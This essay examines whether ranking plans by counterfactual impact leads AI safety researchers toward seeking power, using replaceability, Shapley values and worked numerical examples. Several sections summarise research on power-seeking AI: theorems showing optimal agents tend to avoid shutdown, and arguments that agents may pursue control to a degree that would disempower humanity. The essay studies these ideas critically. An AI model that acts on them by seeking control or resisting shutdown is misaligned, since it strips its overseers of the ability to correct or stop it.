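# Does Counterfactual Impact Reasoning Bias AI Safety Strategy Toward Acquiring Power?

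## What does it mean to rank plans by counterfactual impact?

The counterfactual impact of an act or an agent is the value of the world with it minus the value of the world without it. The concept is central to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the uses of time and money that do the most good. Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, use counterfactual impact to choose jobs, grants and research projects. Some suspect that doing so also pushes them toward plans that put them in control.

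Suppose a safety researcher has two offers. One is a senior post at a frontier AI company, which trains the most capable AI models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists high pay and prestige among the attractions of such jobs, along with stronger models, more computing power and more information than a safety researcher could get outside. The other offer is a place in a group that is writing a safety standard. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is an open call for such help, addressed to people in industry, government, academia and civil society. Many companies might adopt the standard, or hardly any. Writing it is indirect safety work, which lowers AI risk by helping others act well. Other examples are informing the public, training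 researchers and building agreements.

### The formula and the baseline

Nuño Sempere, in *Shapley values*, gives the formula for an agent:

CounterfactualImpact(Agent) = Value(World) − Value(World without Agent)

The same definition applies to an act as to an agent. The usual example, which appears in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who directly saves 100 people by performing 100 operations. If this surgeon had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired another. If the other surgeon would have saved 90 of the same patients, the first one's counterfactual impact is 100 − 90 = 10 lives. Jeff Kaufman's *Replaceability* (2012) does the same calculation for a whole career. If a replacement would have saved 4,000 people, a surgeon who saves 4,400 has an impact of 400 lives, and one who saves 3,600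 has an impact of −400, even though everyone, perhaps including the surgeon, would see someone who saved thousands.

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you had not. The baseline is the wider account of what would have happened otherwise. The impact calculation depends on this baseline, which nobody observes. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why the baseline is hard to guess. The employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate may be much better than the next. And the person who would have taken the job is now free to do good somewhere else, so the effects extend beyond that job.

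Anyone setting the baseline for a senior safety post has to ask whether the post itself will survive, as well as who else would fill it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, who led safety at OpenAI, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The committee writing the standard will presumably meet whether or not the researcher joins, so the impact of joining is how much one more member would improve the text or increase the number of companies that adopt it.

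Ranking the two offers means comparing the overall outcome of accepting each one, including what would happen without the researcher in the option they turned down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the researcher would achieve 10 units of risk reduction in the company post and the likely replacement would achieve 7. Suppose also that the standard is worth 40 units if most companies adopt it, and that the researcher's help would raise the chance of this from 30% to 40%.

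| | Company post | Standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher takes the post | 10 | 30% × 40 = 12 | 22 |
| Researcher writes the standard | 7 | 40% × 40 = 16 | 23 |

The standard wins by one unit, since the researcher adds 3 at the company and 4 on the committee. If the replacement would achieve 5 units instead of 7, the second row falls to 21 and the company post wins, even though the only change is an estimate of how well a stranger would do a job. For the dispute about power, this means that the arithmetic does not inherently favor the company, but it is sensitive to quantities that people have to guess, and a habit of guessing wrong in one direction would be enough to tilt the result.

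### One more unit, or the whole thing

Marginal value is the value of one more unit of effort, and it can be tiny even when the total value is enormous. For example, 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* plots the burden of death and disease in different countries against their number of doctors. The burden falls steeply between 0 and 50 doctors per 100,000 people and then levels off. Britain has about 300, well into the flat part of the curve. The chart shows only a correlation, and richer countries differ in more than their number of doctors, but the shape is plausible. Losing all its doctors would be a disaster for Britain, but gaining one more would have only a slight effect on the nation's health.

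*How many lives does a doctor save?* (2015) distinguishes diminishing returns of this kind from replaceability. Even if nobody filled a missing doctor's place, the remaining doctors would take over the most urgent tasks and drop the least urgent, so the country would lose less than an average doctor's work. For the same reason, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *thinking at the margin*, the area that deserves the most resources overall may be a poor choice for the next person if it already has plenty.

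Both questions come up in real decisions about AI companies, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained a move from a grantmaking organisation to the company that develops the Claude models. Carlsmith felt worse about an AI landscape without Anthropic than about the present one, which is a judgement about removing a whole agent. Carlsmith added that this did not settle the matter, because a person can do good inside a harmful institution, and the decision depended on the effect of one particular person joining. Much of the remaining doubt was about whether Carlsmith could do more valuable work elsewhere. The essay also concedes that Anthropic may already be absorbing too much of the safety community's talent. This worry is about the marginal hire, so someone could share it and still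 believe that the company as a whole does a great deal of good.

### Choosing, taking credit, and being indispensable

People use counterfactual impact both as a choice rule, for deciding what to do next, and as a credit rule, for dividing an achieved result among those who helped produce it. David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* starts from a passage in which the philosopher William MacAskill shifts from the first use to the second. MacAskill begins with advice to someone making a choice: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". The same sentence then defines how much good *you* achieve, which sounds more like a credit rule.

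Manheim's example, the Covid-19 vaccines that Western governments authorised in late 2020, shows why the difference matters. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of producing a vaccine. If two of them are certain to try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, and a third team raises it to 87.5%. The third team's counterfactual impact is therefore 12.5% of the value of a vaccine. That is the right figure for deciding whether the third team should start work, as one of Manheim's commenters pointed out. But it doesn't work as a way to divide credit, because three shares of 12.5% add up to 37.5%, while the teams together produced 87.5%. Measured after the event, each team's counterfactual impact falls to zero if all three succeeded and any one vaccine would have been enough.

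Manheim thinks the problem also affects choices, since the 12.5% holds only while the other teams' decisions are fixed. If all three teams are still deciding, and each assumes the others will go ahead, all three may conclude that the work isn't worth their money. As a remedy, Manheim prefers the Shapley value, which credits each participant with the average value they add across every order in which the participants could have joined. These shares do add up to the total. The commenter denied that a good way of dividing credit is also a good way of choosing.

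Two uses of the formula are also easily confused. It can score an act, such as joining a committee, or a person, by how much worse the world would be if that person vanished. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital saves 100 patients a year with a particular surgeon and would save 40 without her, so her personal score is 60. She then trains a colleague, after which the hospital saves 105 patients a year with her and would save 90 without her. Training the colleague saves 5 more patients a year, but it cuts her personal score from 60 to 15. If she were trying to maximise that score, she would not train the colleague.

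No careful advocate of counterfactual reasoning recommends judging a plan by how much depends on the person carrying it out. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person but damages the patient's spine, when the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery. The bystander was central to the rescue but made the outcome worse. The same article praises an assistant who frees a tenth of a researcher's time and so, by its estimate, has a tenth of the researcher's impact. Still, it is tempting to slip from asking what difference an act makes to asking how much depends on the person. Someone who makes this mistake will see it as a loss to publish a method, train a successor or write a standard that works without its author, and as a gain to become the person on whom everything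 depends.

### What counts as power

In this dispute, power is best understood as the ability to decide outcomes that other people also care about. Some definitions are wider. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, treat power as the ability to pursue diverse goals and regard it as essential to wellbeing. By their definition, a person who learns a language gains power. That is reasonable, but the worry about safety researchers gaining power isn't about gains of this kind. The narrower definition covers only cases where one person's gain in control affects everyone else.

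This kind of power takes several forms. Money lets a funder decide which projects continue. Control of technology lets a company decide who may use a model, and when. Control of information lets a company limit what others know. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. A formal position gives its holder a say in decisions. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he has a role in both a company and government work on standards. Holding both positions limits what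 he can do at the government centre, because he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

A senior company post tends to bring some of each form of power, but standard-setters have power too. In June 2026 the European standards bodies approved their first standard in support of the EU's AI Act, which CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. Someone who drafts such a standard has some say over many companies, while someone in a senior company post has more say over one, and it isn't obvious who has more power. More generally, Tarsney's formal study of artificial agents, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), found that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, one cannot always rank its options by how much power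 they give.

Gaining power is also different from concentrating it, because a person can gain power while power overall becomes more evenly spread. A safety researcher who joins a board that can overrule a chief executive gains power, and more people now share control over the company's decisions. If the same researcher founds a company to get ahead of all the others and dictate terms to them, the researcher is both gaining power and concentrating it. Critics of power-seeking in AI safety sometimes object to gaining power and sometimes to concentrating it, and the second objection rules out far fewer influential jobs.

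### What would count as a bias

In 2022 Ivan Vendrov, who writes on AI safety, observed that many of the most promising accounts of how to make AI safe end up with the structure "acquire power, then use it for good". He attributed this to the habit of thinking in terms of counterfactual impact, together with a bias toward simple plans. He argued that a small agent looking for a clear effect of its own on a very large world will mostly come up with plans that begin by getting power. Vendrov granted that seeking power might sometimes be necessary, but thought it extremely dangerous as a general attitude.

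The rule is biased toward power only if it regularly ranks power-gaining plans above their true value, compared with the alternatives. Showing that it often puts such plans at the top is not enough, because they may belong there. Power is useful for a wide range of goals, including good ones, and a method that ignored this would be faulty. In the invented example, the post was truly worth 3 units and the standard 4. Estimating the post at 5 and the standard at 4 puts the post first by overrating it, while estimating them at 3 and 2 puts the post first by underrating the standard. Either error would be an ordinary mistake if it happened once. The rule is biased if its errors across many such choices tend to favour the option that brings more power.

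Nobody can observe a plan's true value directly, so evidence that estimates are inflated has to be indirect. One kind would be a drawback that estimates regularly leave out, such as resistance from others. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2024 that attempts to gain influence tend to provoke such resistance. Another kind would be a record of plans that were meant to improve safety through influence and achieved less than their planners expected. Counting how many safety researchers chose companies over standards committees would not help much, because they could have made that choice whether the estimates were inflated or correct.

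## Why might this ranking favour plans that gain power?

Vendrov arrived at his claim about power by planning backwards. He imagined an AI company called Magma that develops a system that could transform the world. Its staff run safety checks, decide that the system is safe enough and deploy it slowly, with careful monitoring, but it still causes a catastrophe. Vendrov asked readers to suppose that they could prevent this and to work out how. He advised starting with whatever finally averts the disaster, because almost any project begins with the same steps, such as thinking hard, talking to experts and recruiting people. The decisive change could be to the technology, to the people who decide whether to deploy it, or to the rest of the world's ability to withstand the failure.

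### Looking for a decisive story

Many of the stories Vendrov collected depend on other people. A researcher might find a cheap way to make AI safer, but it averts the catastrophe only if Magma hears about it, can use it and has a reason to. A treaty works only if governments sign it and can enforce it. Machine-learning researchers could force Magma to make safety commitments by refusing to work for careless companies, but many would have to refuse. In one much shorter story, which Vendrov called "almost trivial", you become Magma's chief executive, or the swing vote on its committee, and decide not to deploy the system.

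Someone who wants a clear account of their own effect will find that last story attractive, because once they have the job, a single decision separates the world with them from the world without them. The story is just as clear even though getting the job may be by far the least likely part of the plan, which makes the whole story less probable.

In a similar story, a more careful organisation overtakes Magma. Vendrov pointed out that Magma would still release its dangerous system at about the same time, or sooner if it learned from its rival, so the careful organisation has not yet succeeded and must do something with its lead. He compared it to a philanthropist who turns $1 billion into $100 billion by investing in an AI company and still needs a plan for spending the money. He regarded a technical lead as a form of power, largely interchangeable with money or political influence, except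 for safety work that requires access to the most capable models.

Vendrov's catalogue supports the claim that a story tends to get shorter as its main character gains more control, so a preference for short stories will tend to favour control. The catalogue doesn't establish the broader claim that most clear, simple stories involve seeking power. He didn't count them, and many of the ones he describes leave their author with no special control over Magma.

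The exercise also begins by assuming that the reader's actions can avert the catastrophe. Vendrov thought this was useful, since any lasting solution would have to deal with Magma too. But very few people will ever be able to avert a catastrophe through their own actions. Far more people add a little to something that many others are doing, and the assumption leaves out such contributions. Vendrov returned to them at the end, when he recommended helping someone else with a decisive act, studying its possible consequences, or creating conditions in which more people attempt it. He thought that no single story of this kind was likely to be decisive, but that together they would account for most of a person's expected impact.

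### Effects that nobody can trace

If Vendrov is right about where most of the impact lies, a planner who counts only the effects they can trace will miss much of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner is comparing two plans. Plan C, which aims at control, has a 1% chance of putting the planner in charge of a decisive AI project, which would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Its expected value is 1% × 20 = 0.2 points. Plan I, which is indirect, gives modest help to 30 groups, including regulators, journalists and researchers. Helping each group cuts the risk by 0.01 points, for a total of 0.3. The planner can trace the effects for only ten of the groups, and so scores Plan I at 0.1, below Plan C.

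| | True value | Share the planner can trace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 0.2 | All | 0.2 |
| Plan I | 0.3 | One third | 0.1 |

Plan C ranks above plan I, although plan I would do 50% more good. Plan I would rank higher only if the planner could trace more than two-thirds of its effects. The ranking is wrong even if the planner doesn't exaggerate plan C, and leaving out plan C's costs would widen the gap.

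Planners apply this filter because they need to explain the figure to a funder, a colleague or themselves. The filter isn't part of the formula for counterfactual impact, which also counts untraceable effects.

The filter tilts the ranking toward power only to the extent that control makes effects easier to trace. It often does, because a person who controls a decision can point to the moment when things could have gone otherwise. When a regulator asks better questions after reading five reports and talking to a dozen people, nobody can say which report or conversation made the difference. But power and traceable effects don't always go together. A powerful politician's influence on the attitudes of a generation is harder to trace than a surgeon's effects, which are fairly easy to trace.

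However, untraceable effects may be zero or harmful, and a planner who gives them full credit could justify almost anything. A fairer method would be to estimate the untraced share from similar past work, with a wide margin of error. In the example, the planner would find out what earlier help to regulators and journalists achieved, instead of entering zero for the 20 groups whose results the planner can't see.

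### From responsibility to control

Ben Hoffman reached a similar worry five years before Vendrov, in *Against responsibility* (2017), by thinking about the moral outlook of effective altruists. He argued that people who take responsibility for something try to control it, so people who feel responsible for everything will try to control everything.

Hoffman gave the example of two donors. Alice gives to a society that cures rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob gives to the Against Malaria Foundation, which does far more good with the money. An outsider who could direct extra funds to one of them would choose Bob. Hoffman argued that a wholly impartial person would have no reason to judge differently if they were Bob. On this view, Bob has given up any special claim to his own money, so he has no principled objection to moving Alice's money to himself. He would respect her choices only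 as a personal indulgence or a tactical concession. If Bob decides that someone else has better judgement, by the same reasoning he should help that person gain control.

By this stage, according to Hoffman, the planner sees other people as objects with predictable behaviour, and their independence mostly as a threat to the plan. The planner is tempted to withhold information that others might misuse, and to tell them simplified stories that will get them to act correctly. Counterfactual reasoning can encourage this attitude. Setting a baseline involves predicting what everyone else will do, and planners often then hold those predictions fixed, as the vaccine teams did in Manheim's example. After predicting what a regulator will do without them, a planner can easily start treating the regulator as a fixed part of the situation.

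Hoffman thought he saw this attitude at GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. GiveWell's impact page reported how much money it had moved and how many people had visited its website, but gave no independent measure of the good that followed. Hoffman thought this implied that people had not been doing much with their money anyway, so nothing was lost when GiveWell gained influence over it. He weakened this charge in a footnote, where he said that GiveWell's fuller annual report did look at where the money would otherwise have gone. The report found that about a quarter of the donations GiveWell influenced would have gone to other charities working in developing countries, and another quarter to charities in developed ones.

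The argument is weakest where it moves from counting consequences to taking control. Someone can care about all the consequences of their acts and still conclude that other people should make most of the decisions, perhaps because those people know more. Hoffman described universal personal responsibility as close to consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right, but not identical to it. If each person is responsible for everything, the same outcome is counted once for every person involved. His objections to control are largely about results. He argued that people who try to dominate others lose the benefits of trade and the division of labour, and become a bottleneck if they win. A commenter replied that a consequentialist can take such harms into account. Hoffman's argument works better as an account of how well-meaning people go wrong than as a proof that they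 must, and he added that many effective altruists were doing good work for good reasons.

His point about rivals is harder to answer. A plan to acquire control first and do good afterwards begins with a step that is useful for almost any goal, so many people will try it, using much the same methods. Hoffman concluded that nobody should expect to win without some massive advantage. Suppose 20 groups each believe they have a 10% chance of gaining sole control of the same project. Only one can succeed, so their true chances add up to at most 100% and average at most 5%, which means that on average they overestimate their chances at least twofold. Twenty groups working to improve the same safety standard face no such limit, because they can all succeed together. This error would produce a real bias, because planners who judge their chances by their own talent and determination, and forget how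 many talented rivals they have, will repeatedly overrate plans like plan C.

Well-meaning groups could try to avoid the contest by uniting behind one of them. Hoffman doubted that this would work, because anyone can claim to want power for the greater good. Even sincere allies may become rivals. When the Roman empire grew too big for one ruler, emperors began choosing a second to govern half of it. The two men were often close relatives, but their halves acted as rivals about as often as allies.

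### Why power suits almost any goal

Hoffman's remark that control appeals to people with many different goals is an informal version of instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources and control, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known statement of it in 2012, with AI in mind. Even without knowing an agent's goals, we can guess that more money, more information and a longer life would help it achieve them.

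Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the thesis into mathematics. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

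POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

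For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. Having the choice makes the agent better off on average across the goals it might have.

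Turner and a co-author later used the video game Pac-Man to show how the proofs work. Suppose a player who goes left runs into a ghost and dies, while a player who goes right can reach either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest value in only two of them, so staying alive is best in the other four. The general result covers choices between two sets of possible futures, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as the smaller one. Shutdown usually leads to a single permanent state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

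These proofs concern agents that always make the best possible choice, which real agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that requirement. It shows that agents still tend to seek power if their way of making decisions is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their settings, such as their goals, can switch their choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. For example, a procedure that always picks the most valuable outcome is retargetable, but one that always goes left whatever its settings is not. This makes the result more applicable to human planning. A consultant who will write a strategy for any client is highly retargetable, while someone who refuses to deceive people for any cause is less so, because no change of cause will make deceptive plans acceptable to them.

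These proofs use a wide sense of power, in which learning a language counts as gaining it. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledged that they did not yet understand formally when seeking power takes it away from anyone else. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a case in which it doesn't. If some friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, each has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest once people want different things and won't give way. People who work on AI safety share a broad goal, but they disagree about how to reach it, which is enough to put them in competition for control.

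Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, warned against reading such results as facts about the world alone. If a hallway has a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, each behind a one-way door, the layout prevents a visitor with only a few minutes from having both fruits, but which room the visitor enters depends on the visitor. Turner also separated two claims that people often confuse: that most goals reward similar actions, and that most plans that achieve some very hard goal are dangerous. Vendrov's argument is closer to the second, since he assumes that someone averts a catastrophe and then considers what the ways of doing so have in common. By Turner's reasoning, any such claim depends on how planners come up with plans and choose among them. Vendrov would presumably agree, since he blames planners' taste for clear and simple plans.

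A commenter replied to Turner that counting the possibilities can still be a good first explanation. Someone who closes a sliding door between two equal containers of gas will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, whoever they are, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. Similarly, if nearly every way of averting an AI catastrophe involved gaining control, planners of any temperament would mostly end up seeking it, and would be right to do so.

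### From useful to pursued

Showing that power would help with most goals does not show that anyone will pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides the usual argument about AI into three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would probably do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish this last claim, which the case for catastrophe needs. He uses himself as an example: money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with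 it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people sometimes seek money, but far fewer would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

Thorstad also objects to the theorems' reliance on counting possible arrangements of values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to be a criminal. In another example, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which an agent can do nothing but count sheep. Judging by the number of states, most agents should now choose to go there. If a sensible agent would see that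 these states are all much the same, then their number is a poor guide to what agents will do.

The same difficulty affects any claim about "most" plans for AI safety. Vendrov showed how to turn one decisive act into many indirect plans, by helping with it, studying it or encouraging others to attempt it. Anyone who counted each variation separately would find that most plans were cooperative. The count depends on how finely the plans are divided, so better evidence comes from which plans people actually think of and how they score them.

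Thorstad illustrates his objection with people, so its basic point applies easily to human planners. A researcher who could win control of a board by lying to it may refuse, however useful the control would be. But most of the power-gaining plans in this dispute, such as taking a senior post, raising money or founding a company, are legal and respectable. They can also bring high pay and prestige, so a planner's other values may favour them. The charge of bias is also a much weaker claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because it requires only that planners regularly score ordinary influential jobs somewhat too high, which they could do without wanting to rule the world.

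Moral purpose can also weaken the scruples, such as fairness and respect for others, that Thorstad expects to hold people back. Hoffman's Bob has come to see respect for others as an indulgence that leads to deaths, so it restrains him much less than it would restrain an ordinary thief, who knows that stealing is selfish. How many safety researchers resemble Bob is an empirical question, and Hoffman's only evidence is his impressions of people he knew.

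The theorems are also most useful when nobody knows what an agent wants, whereas safety planners have a known goal, which is to prevent a catastrophe. An example from Tarsney's paper shows why this matters. Suppose there are four possible futures. One kind of power lets its holder rule out any one future, leaving the other three equally likely. A second kind lets its holder raise the chance of any one future to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Someone who cares only about avoiding one terrible future should choose the first power, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of that future happening. Someone who cares only about reaching one wonderful future should choose the second, which gives them a 1/2 chance of reaching it instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to show that options can't always be ranked by power. The case suggests that the most useful power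 for safety planners may be a veto, which a board or a regulator can hold over a dangerous release without running the project.

Tarsney also found that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that, and where seeking power is risky and closes off other good things, such as a quiet private life. Most careers in AI safety are pursued under these ordinary conditions. But Plan C's value depends on the belief that one project will be decisive. People who believe this, including those who hope to carry out a pivotal act, think the project could bring near-absolute power, so they are more strongly drawn to seek it.

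### Is the cooperative plan a real option?

As a remedy, Vendrov proposed a general bias away from seeking power and toward cooperation, bargaining and making agreements easier to reach. He also thought most people should aim to delay a catastrophe rather than prevent it once and for all. One commenter objected that this was at least partly a "fabricated option", meaning one that looks available only because nobody has thought it through. The commenter called the choice to seek power sad but necessary, and suspected that people believed in a gentler alternative because they badly wanted one to exist.

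Vendrov asked what was incoherent about trying to delay a catastrophe or helping existing centres of power reach agreements. The reader answered that commercial incentives push AI companies to make their systems more capable while doing almost nothing for safety. On this view, the leading developer needs a long lead over its competitors to have time to be careful, and it should be an organisation free of those incentives, acting more or less alone. Vendrov replied that he had meant efforts such as improving collaboration between the leading laboratories, not simply supporting the companies.

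He then suggested that they really disagreed about how much commercial incentives constrain those laboratories. He thought the leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain could all delay deploying a system by at least a few months, and probably by several years, before shareholders sued or new companies hired away their key staff. The reader agreed that this was the main disagreement, but was pessimistic about a delay of several years. Unless the safety teams controlled which capabilities a company added, the reader expected the other teams to carry on, because they would not be paid for stopping.

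The answer directly affects plan I's score. If companies can wait without serious harm to themselves, helping many regulators, researchers and company staff may achieve a good deal, and a planner who gives that help little credit is making a mistake. If they can't, plan I's true value might be 0.03 points instead of 0.3, and plan C should rank first. But the reader's alternative has to pass the same test. An organisation that leads the field without commercial incentives would need enormous computing power and staff willing to turn down better offers. The reader didn't explain where either would come from.

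## Does the fault lie in the rule or in how people apply it?

Vendrov and his reader disagreed about how long AI companies can delay, a fact that any method of choosing would have needed. Vendrov's original complaint, in *AI Safety Endgame Stories*, went further. He blamed both the counterfactual framing, which is a rule, and planners' preference for simple plans, which is a habit. A rule can be sound even if most people apply it badly.

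### Why the baseline cancels

The best defence of the rule takes one line. Suppose a planner must choose between acts A and B, and let W be the value of the world if the planner had never been there to choose. Then:

Impact(A) − Impact(B) = [Value(A) − W] − [Value(B) − W] = Value(A) − Value(B)

W is the same whichever act the planner chooses, so it cancels when the planner compares acts. The act with the highest counterfactual impact is therefore the one that leads to the best world, given how everyone else behaves. A planner who badly misestimates W will claim too much or too little credit, but will still choose the right act.

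Engineers who train teams of AI agents use this result. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves it for teams whose members act in turn and share one reward. Each agent's score is the team's reward minus a baseline. As long as the baseline depends only on what earlier agents did, the score ranks the agent's options exactly as the team's reward does. Engineers subtract the baseline to remove variation that the agent didn't cause, which makes the score easier to learn from. An older score of this kind is called "wonderful life utility". *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* traces the name to the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

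The score has to cover effects on everyone, including people outside the planner's project. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example in which six drivers travel between two towns by two equally good roads, each at a cost of 83 units. A new link is then built between the roads. A lone driver would save a great deal by using it, but when all six choose the route with the lowest cost to themselves, each driver's cost rises to 92. By the paper's cost formulas, the first driver to take the shortcut saves 2 units but adds 28 to the other five drivers' combined cost, so that driver's counterfactual impact is a net loss of 26. In the paper's simulations of computer networks, costs were up to 32% higher when each router chose the lowest-cost path for its own traffic than when routers learned from scores designed to serve the whole network.

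For a human planner, "given how everyone else behaves" means holding fixed how others are disposed to react, not what they will do. Deshmukh and colleagues hold fixed what earlier agents have already done, but they let later agents respond and count those responses as part of the act's effect. If founding a company would lead a rival to speed up or colleagues to stop sharing their results, those reactions count toward the value of founding it, as does the chance that the founder would misuse the power gained. However, the proof assumes that only one person chooses at a time. Several people who choose at the same time can each be right about the others and still do badly, as Manheim's vaccine teams might.

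### Plan C with its costs included

Plan C's value of 0.2 points came entirely from its 1% chance of success. Suppose that each failed attempt alarms rivals, speeds up a race and adds 0.15 points of risk. Then the plan's value is:

1% × 20 − 99% × 0.15 = 0.2 − 0.1485 ≈ 0.05

Plan C has lost three-quarters of its value. The harm from failure is tiny compared with the benefit of success, but failure is 99 times as likely. Plan C now ranks below plan I, whether plan I gets its true value of 0.3 or only the 0.1 that the planner can trace. Plan C would still rank higher if Vendrov's reader were right about the companies and plan I were worth only 0.03.

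Success could also raise the risk. Suppose a planner who gained control had a one-in-eight chance of misusing it or making an honest mistake, and either would raise the risk by 20 points instead of lowering it by 20. Success would then lower the risk by 15 points on average, and a 1% chance of success would lower it by 0.15 points, barely enough to offset the expected harm from failure.

These numbers are invented, and we would need evidence to know how much harm real bids for influence provoke. But a defender of the rule can fairly reply that the definition already counts all these harms, since the faster race is part of the world the act produces. A planner who scored plan C at 0.2 misjudged the plan's effects.

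The reply that the rule works if people estimate correctly is true, but it would protect any rule whose definition includes everything that matters, and it doesn't explain how to estimate correctly. If people who use a rule keep making errors in the same direction, they may do better with a different rule, even if the first would work for someone who made no errors. The defence therefore depends on whether people's errors are systematic and whether they favour acquiring power.

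### When the baseline moves

A planner can make one mistake even with all the facts right. The baseline, W, cancels only if it is the same for every option. It is the same if we imagine the planner disappearing before choosing, but not if we imagine the planner acting first and then disappearing, because each act leaves behind a different world.

Suppose a project has a single funder, whose money fails to arrive 10% of the time. The funder could recruit an independent backup who is just as reliable. The project would then go unfunded only 1% of the time.

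| | Chance of success with the first funder | Chance if the first funder then leaves | Loss if the first funder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| Backup added | 99% | 90% | 9 points |

The value of recruiting the backup is 9 points, the difference between the two rows of the first column. The last column measures how indispensable the first funder is, and recruiting the backup lowers that figure from 90 points to 9. Sempere's formula for an agent's impact gives the last column when applied after the recruitment. Like the surgeon guarding her personal score, a funder who tried to keep that figure high would refuse to recruit the backup, even though doing so would cut the project's chance of failure from 10% to 1%.

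This mistake favours power in particular. Before the backup arrives, the funder can end the project by leaving, so the staff have good reason to do what the funder wants. Afterwards the same threat is a tenth as strong. Being indispensable doesn't always bring power. The only engineer who understands an old billing system may be very hard to replace and still have no say in how the company is run. But when a person already controls money or permission, guarding their indispensability is nearly the same as guarding their power. A planner can avoid the mistake by scoring the act, without losing anything the rule was meant to provide.

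### Errors in the estimates

In practice, people rarely compare two whole worlds. They ask, for each job separately, what would happen without them. In the choice between the company post and the safety standard, they have to guess two baselines, 7 units for the post and 12 for the standard, and these separate guesses don't cancel when the options are compared. A researcher who wants the post can justify taking it by assuming that the stranger who would otherwise get it would do it badly. If the researcher accepts, nobody will see how well the stranger would have done.

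The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing experts' predictions, calls counterfactuals the "soft underbelly" of people's political and economic beliefs. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that in the 1980s many American liberals feared President Reagan would drive Soviet leaders back toward Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side foresaw Gorbachev's reforms. After the Soviet collapse, conservatives said Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said the Soviet economy would have failed anyway. Each side had picked the baseline that suited it, and most people on both sides thought they were stating facts. Tetlock also found that events to which experts gave an 85% chance happened only about 65% or 70% of the time. Unlike baselines, those predictions could eventually be checked against events.

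Planners can justify what they already want by choosing a convenient baseline. Someone who hopes for a senior post will imagine a careless replacement, while someone who distrusts AI companies will imagine a capable one. These errors add up to a bias toward power only if planners mostly want power, or if they share a baseline that supports seeking it. One such baseline is the belief that someone worse would build the technology anyway. Ngo has given historical examples of this belief.

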